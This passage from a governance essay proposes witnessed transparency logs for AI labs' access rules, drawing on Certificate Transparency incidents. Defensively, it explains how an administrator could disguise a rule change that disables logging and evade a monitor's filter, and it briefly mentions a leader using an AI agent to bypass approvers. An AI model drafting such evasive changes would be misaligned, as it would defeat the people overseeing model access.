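The lab could still cheat when choosing the "final" checkpoint. If it named the one for size 5, version 6 would disappear from the official history. Witnesses would accept this, because they have no earlier checkpoint for the new log. Readers should therefore ask the witnesses for the last checkpoint they cosigned in the old log, and reject a new log that starts from any other. Similarly, when a log stops accepting certificates, Chrome publishes the log's final size so that monitors can check that it does not grow.

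A successor log also cannot prove which rules applied between the old log's last cosignature and its own first cosignature. If the enforcement point refuses requests when it has no recent checkpoint, the lab cannot use that gap to apply an unlogged rule. If it accepts them, an investigator would need the decision records from the gap to establish which rules applied.

### Keeping full copies outside the lab

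The lab can recover from most accidents if it has a full copy. It rebuilds the tree from the copy and checks that the result is R6. If two copies differ, the one that produces R6 is genuine, so nobody has to decide which holder to believe.

Large certificate logs are hard to copy. When Valsorda's group closed a log in January 2026, the archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item, so the group shared it through BitTorrent instead (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Ayer objected that a new monitor could not check what the final checkpoint covered without downloading the archive. A policy log would fit on a memory stick, but its contents are secret, so a public copy could contain only the salted commitments. That copy would preserve the hashes but not the rules, so the lab would need one of the outside deposits of full texts to recover the text of version 3.

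The copies need to be independent too. According to DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, when Chrome first accepted file-based logs, it also required every certificate to have a receipt from an older kind of log, partly because it feared that several logs running new software might fail together. A lab that gave three organisations the same copying program would run a similar risk. Somebody also has to read the copies regularly. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, describes a damaged index that probably went unnoticed for six days because nobody had requested the affected certificates. The entries had survived, so the operator, Sectigo, could rebuild the index.

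### Protecting and replacing the signing key

The lab can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder like the one at DigiCert could then use the key only while they had access to the device. But an administrator who controls the log server could still make the device sign a false checkpoint. A better device would store the last checkpoint it signed and require a consistency proof before signing another.

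Ayer lists two operator mistakes that produced conflicting signed roots. In 2016, an operator reused a real log's key for a test log, and in 2020, another connected a test log to a live system. Sunlight, a program for running file-based logs, guards against these mistakes with a shared lock that detects reused keys and stops two servers from writing to the same log.

To change keys routinely, the lab can log the new public key under the old one and wait for a quorum of witnesses before switching. This is unsafe after a theft, because the thief could announce a new key too. The lab should therefore register a recovery key when it first sets up the log, and keep it offline in another building. After a theft, outsiders must permanently reject the old key. Chrome records the keys of rejected logs so that no operator can reuse them.

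A dishonest lab might also claim that a thief had signed an embarrassing checkpoint. DigiCert moved its estimate of when the break-in happened by a few hours, probably in good faith, but a lab could move its estimate back by months. To prevent this, the lab could agree to be bound by any checkpoint that a quorum of witnesses has cosigned, unless it reports a theft within two days.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a breach

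Chrome tells log operators its standards in advance, which Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, summarises as 99% availability and 100% correctness. A log can be offline for about three and a half days a year, but it may never contradict itself. In October 2025, Chrome added an explanation of how it judges the severity of incidents (DeBlasio, 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*).

Chrome also encourages log operators in trouble to stop accepting certificates rather than miss a deadline for adding them. DigiCert did this when its Yeti 2025 log became overloaded in April 2025 (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*). It added 12 database servers and reopened the log in early May, but the log had unrecoverable errors by July, and Chrome retired it (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). A lab with a failing log could likewise freeze its access policy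 until the log was sound.

A lab and its regulator could agree on rules like these:

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The log is offline, within an agreed yearly limit | Fault |
| An entry is damaged, and the lab restores it from an outside copy that matches the cosigned root | Fault, which the lab must report |
| Nobody can produce an entry that matches the cosigned root | Breach, whatever the cause |
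| The lab's key has signed two conflicting checkpoints | Breach, unless the lab reported a theft of the key in time |

An honest lab could be penalized under the third rule for losing version 3 by accident, but outside copies make that unlikely. If the lab and two outside holders each had a 1% chance of losing version 3 in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing all three copies would be one in a million. The chance would be higher if they shared software or a supplier. An insider could stop version 3 from reaching the outside holders, so the enforcement point should reject any version that lacks their receipts.

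## Who reads the log and what follows from a discovery

Cosignatures and outside copies preserve the text of version 3, but a monitor has to read the entry to discover that this version let an executive use a model without logging. For each new version, the monitor checks the text against the logged commitment, compares it with the previous version, works out who gained which powers, and asks whether the right people approved the change.

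### A correctly logged change that misleads its reader

The edited line doesn't always show who gained what. Suppose that version 8 contains these two rules:

```
allow    queries to the unreleased model
if       the requester belongs to "leadership"

record   every query
if       the requester belongs to "all-employees"
```

The only change in version 9 is that an administrator removes the executive from "all-employees", giving the reason as a move to the parent company's payroll. Two approvers sign, and the witnesses cosign the entry before it takes effect. The executive still belongs to "leadership" and can still use the model, but the recording rule no longer applies. Version 9 therefore has the same effect as version 3 but never expires. A reader who sees a name leaving a group will probably assume that the executive has lost access.

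A monitor can catch this by comparing outcomes instead of texts. A program can evaluate every combination of person, model and action under both versions and list those whose results differ, including any that the software would no longer record. At 1,000 evaluations a second, checking three million combinations under both versions takes 100 minutes. For version 9, the list would be short and contain only the executive's requests. The comparison wouldn't show whether the executive had really changed employer or whether the approvers had understood what they were signing, so a person would have to ask.

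### How Google caught Symantec

Website owners have an easier job because they know which certificates they requested. At about 19:20 GMT on September 14, 2015, a brand owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the Certificate Transparency logs, where Chrome had required certificates of that class to appear since January (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The certificate was valid for only one day and had probably expired by the time Google announced the discovery on September 18. Symantec attributed the certificate to internal testing and had dismissed staff by the next day (Markham, 2015, *Pre-cert misissuance*).

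Symantec then investigated itself and reported 23 test certificates issued without the owners' knowledge, covering five organisations. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more with only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Google passed its findings to other companies that decide which issuers to trust. On October 12, Symantec announced that another audit had found 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec had all its own records but missed certificates that outsiders could find in a public log. An AI developer's first internal review of its access rules could be just as incomplete, even if everyone involved was honest.

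Google could also punish Symantec, because Chrome decides which certificates to accept. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016, and warned that Chrome might flag any that did not comply. It also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the extra certificates, and said it expected an outside audit. The auditors would have to check, among other things, whether Symantec's own audit logs were reasonably protected against tampering. Nobody outside an AI lab has comparable control over the software that applies the lab's access rules.

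### Certificates that nobody noticed for 18 months

Logging did much less good in the case of 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian issuer, created 12 certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

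Fina had put the certificates in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitoring service that alerts customers to certificates they did not request. Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing the certificates for its own address. The service did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Its filtering left too many alerts for staff to review. Because of the number of alerts, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

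Outsiders noticed the problem first. Somebody posted about a suspicious certificate on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first one. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its official channel on September 2 and 3, then picked up a message on a public mailing list at 10:59 UTC on September 3. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 06:33 the next morning. It took 18 months for anyone to report the problem, two days for a report to reach the right people, and less than 20 hours to fix it.

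In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) publicly listed three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid on September 3. By the end of the next day, other readers had added several suspect certificates from Fina, including one for an address assigned to Oracle.

A lab's log would be far smaller, but reading 500 membership changes a day at two minutes each would still take almost 17 hours. The monitor would need a program to pick out the important changes, and an administrator who knew how the program chose them could write a change that it would not flag.

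### How complete are monitoring services?

Most website owners leave reading the certificate logs to specialist services. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five of these services on 6,000 websites. They had no complete list of certificates, so they combined the results of all five services and checked each service against the combined list. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the services missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the certificates. The services did better on less popular sites, where the best one missed 0.1%. One service had left some certificates unprocessed for more than a year.

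The findings are disputed. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list about this line of research, Andrew Ayer replied that the researchers had incorrectly used Cert Spotter, Ayer's own service. According to Ayer, they had read only the first of several pages of results and could not name any valid certificate that Cert Spotter had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but the objection is specific and casts serious doubt on the 47.1% figure for Cert Spotter. It does not explain the gaps at the other four services. One of them, Censys, told the researchers that problems during a data migration might have caused its gaps.

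For *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues inspected six certificate-monitoring services over 52 days in 2020 and found 14 possible flaws. One service's search was case-sensitive, so a search for "facebook" would miss a certificate for "fAceBOoK". An attacker could use this to hide a false certificate in a public log. Sun and colleagues propose that independent "watchers" regularly compare the services' answers. A lab could similarly give its log to two monitors that use different software and investigate any change that only one of them reports.

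Li and colleagues also suggest that issuers create test certificates to see whether the services find them. The approvers at a lab could occasionally log a harmless change that resembles version 9 and time how long the monitors take to question it. Symantec and Fina explained their unauthorised certificates as tests, and a lab caught with version 3 might try the same excuse. The approvers could rule this out by depositing a sealed description of each test with an outside organisation beforehand, so that any suspicious change without one would count as real.

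### Employees and board members

Employees outside the team that administers the rules are well placed to judge a change, since they may know, for example, whether the executive moved to the parent company. They can also read confidential text without the lab sending it to anyone outside. But the lab can fire them or forbid them to discuss what they have read. Labs publish too little about their internal systems for outsiders to know which employees can see the full rules today.

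Board members have more authority, and in many companies they can dismiss the chief executive. They meet only occasionally, so they would need someone to read the log for them. The internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues propose could do this annually, continuously or at any interval in between. They note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual review might cover three models at once. The EU's code of practice asks developers to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages its most serious risks properly. Gomez and colleagues also cite a concern that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the chief executive controls the board, an auditor's report on version 3 might lead to no action.

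### Outside evaluators in 2026

Evaluators have recently gained much closer access to AI developers. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. METR had been working at the company since August 12 on a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff until October 29, included about 15 interviews, and involved no payment from Anthropic.

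METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An earlier agreement let Anthropic veto a review entirely, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions.

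Even with these limits, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The company's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with the full text of version 9 could likewise object if the lab's public summary said only that an employee had left a group.

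OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

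A witnessed log would be useful under terms like Apollo's. If an employee told an assessor about the executive's week of unlogged use, the entry for version 3 would be independent evidence, and OpenAI's refusal to confirm the conversation would matter less. But METR's November study was about the pace of research, and Apollo's project is about whether models work against their developers, so a lab that wanted an evaluator to monitor its access rules would have to name them in the contract. The contract could also guarantee the evaluator's right to publish how many entries it had read, how many widened access to weights or switched off logging, and whether the lab had withheld any.

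*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra finds most companies' safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. A claim about access rules, such as that version 3 exempted someone from logging, is precise enough to check, but only by people who can read the text of the rules.

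### What the law requires

Regulators can require access that evaluators have to negotiate for. But California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice mainly concern a developer's general safety plan. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan describing how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Within 30 days of making a material change to the plan, they must publish the new version with a justification. The RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their plans and material changes to them. Developers that sign the voluntary EU code agree to keep a dated record of changes to their plans and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

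None of these rules requires a developer to publish or report each change to its access policy. A lab could add version 3 without changing its safety plan. If the lab had promised in the plan to log all use of unreleased models, version 3 would break that promise, and the log entry would be strong evidence against the lab. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the plan. But if the lab had promised only "appropriate access controls", a lawyer could argue that version 3 was consistent with the plan.

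The required reports on internal use might not cover version 3 either. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a new one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A rule change made between two such models would not trigger a new report.

Several states passed laws on outside audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's summary, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the one that requires audits. Developers of the most advanced models must have an independent audit every year, and the law sets rules for access, record-keeping and publishing the results. California's SB 813 starts a process for setting audit standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Under Virginia's HB 797, a state commission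 is to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The Illinois audits are the most likely of these measures to lead an outsider to read a lab's access rules, because the same law requires safety plans to cover cybersecurity and internal governance. But an auditor who reads the log once a year will see each change, on average, six months after it was made.

### How long detection takes

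The delay between a bad rule change and its reversal has four parts: the witnesses must cosign the entry, a monitor must read it, somebody must work out what it means, and somebody with enough authority must act.

| Stage | Monitor on duty day and night | Reviewer on weekdays | Quarterly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosigning | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Reading | 5 minutes | 1 day | 45 days |
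| Interpreting | 1 hour | 2 days | 14 days |
| Acting | 1 hour | 3 days | 30 days |
| Total | About 2 hours | About 6 days | About 3 months |

The quarterly audit has an average reading delay of 45 days because a change could occur at any point in the quarter. Cosigning hardly affects any of the totals, so a lab with slow readers would gain almost nothing from faster witnesses.

If the misuse would last for a time M and detection takes a shorter time D, then the fraction of the misuse that detection prevents is

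```
1 − D / M
```

With a weekday reviewer, D is six days. The reviewer would prevent 80% of a month of unlogged use, but only the last day of the executive's week of use. A monitor on duty day and night would stop the executive after about two hours. Neither would stop someone who needed only an hour. Copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, and reversing the rule afterwards does not undo the copying.

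The lab can deal with fast misuse by delaying rule changes. The enforcement point could wait a week after the witnesses have cosigned a change before applying it, if the change widens access to weights or switches off logging. The weekday reviewer would have time to object before anybody could use the new permission. Somebody independent of the chief executive would need the power to block the change during that week. The delay would inconvenience legitimate research, and the lab would need an exception for emergencies, though few emergencies require using a model without logging.

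### Does likely exposure deter?

People may decide against misuse if they expect others to find out. Suppose that somebody would gain G from getting away with it and lose L if exposed and punished, and that the probability of exposure is p. On average, misuse is a bad bet if

```
p × L > (1 − p) × G,   that is, if   p > G / (G + L)
```

If someone would lose four times as much from exposure as they would gain from the abuse, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter them. A manager who skips a safeguard to meet a deadline gains little and could lose a career, so even an occasional reader of the log may deter them. Forethought's claim that many potential abusers are opportunists also supports this.

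Leaders who expect to win quickly have less reason to care about exposure. If they plan to seize control of a state, they might value the gain at nine times the loss, and the chance of exposure would have to be above 90% to deter them. Exposure after they have won may not hurt them, so p should include only exposure that comes in time to stop them. An annual audit would hardly affect their decision, and neither would the legal penalties, since SB 53 as enacted caps them at $1 million per violation.

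The evidence from certificates is mixed. Google's treatment of Symantec did not make every other issuer careful. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla later decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large issuer, after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. But Symantec and Fina blamed mistakes in testing, and the risk of exposure cannot deter people who don't realise they are breaking a rule. Backdated stock options are a better comparison because the executives acted deliberately. Most of the suspicious price pattern disappeared under the two-day filing rule, though some executives may have stopped because backdating had become impractical, not because they feared exposure. The pattern persisted among late filers, which suggests that a reporting rule deters less when nobody enforces it.

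A leader who does not fear exposure may still need help from people who do. Version 3 needs an author and two approvers, whose names go into a record that none of them can erase. They might share little of the leader's gain, and Symantec's dismissal of staff within days shows how quickly a company can blame its employees. An administrator could refuse the order by pointing out that outsiders would see the change. This protection weakens if the leader can have an AI agent write the change and can appoint loyal approvers. The week's delay does not depend on anyone's fear of punishment, so it could still stop such a leader if the monitors read the entry in time and the leader cannot bypass the enforcement point.
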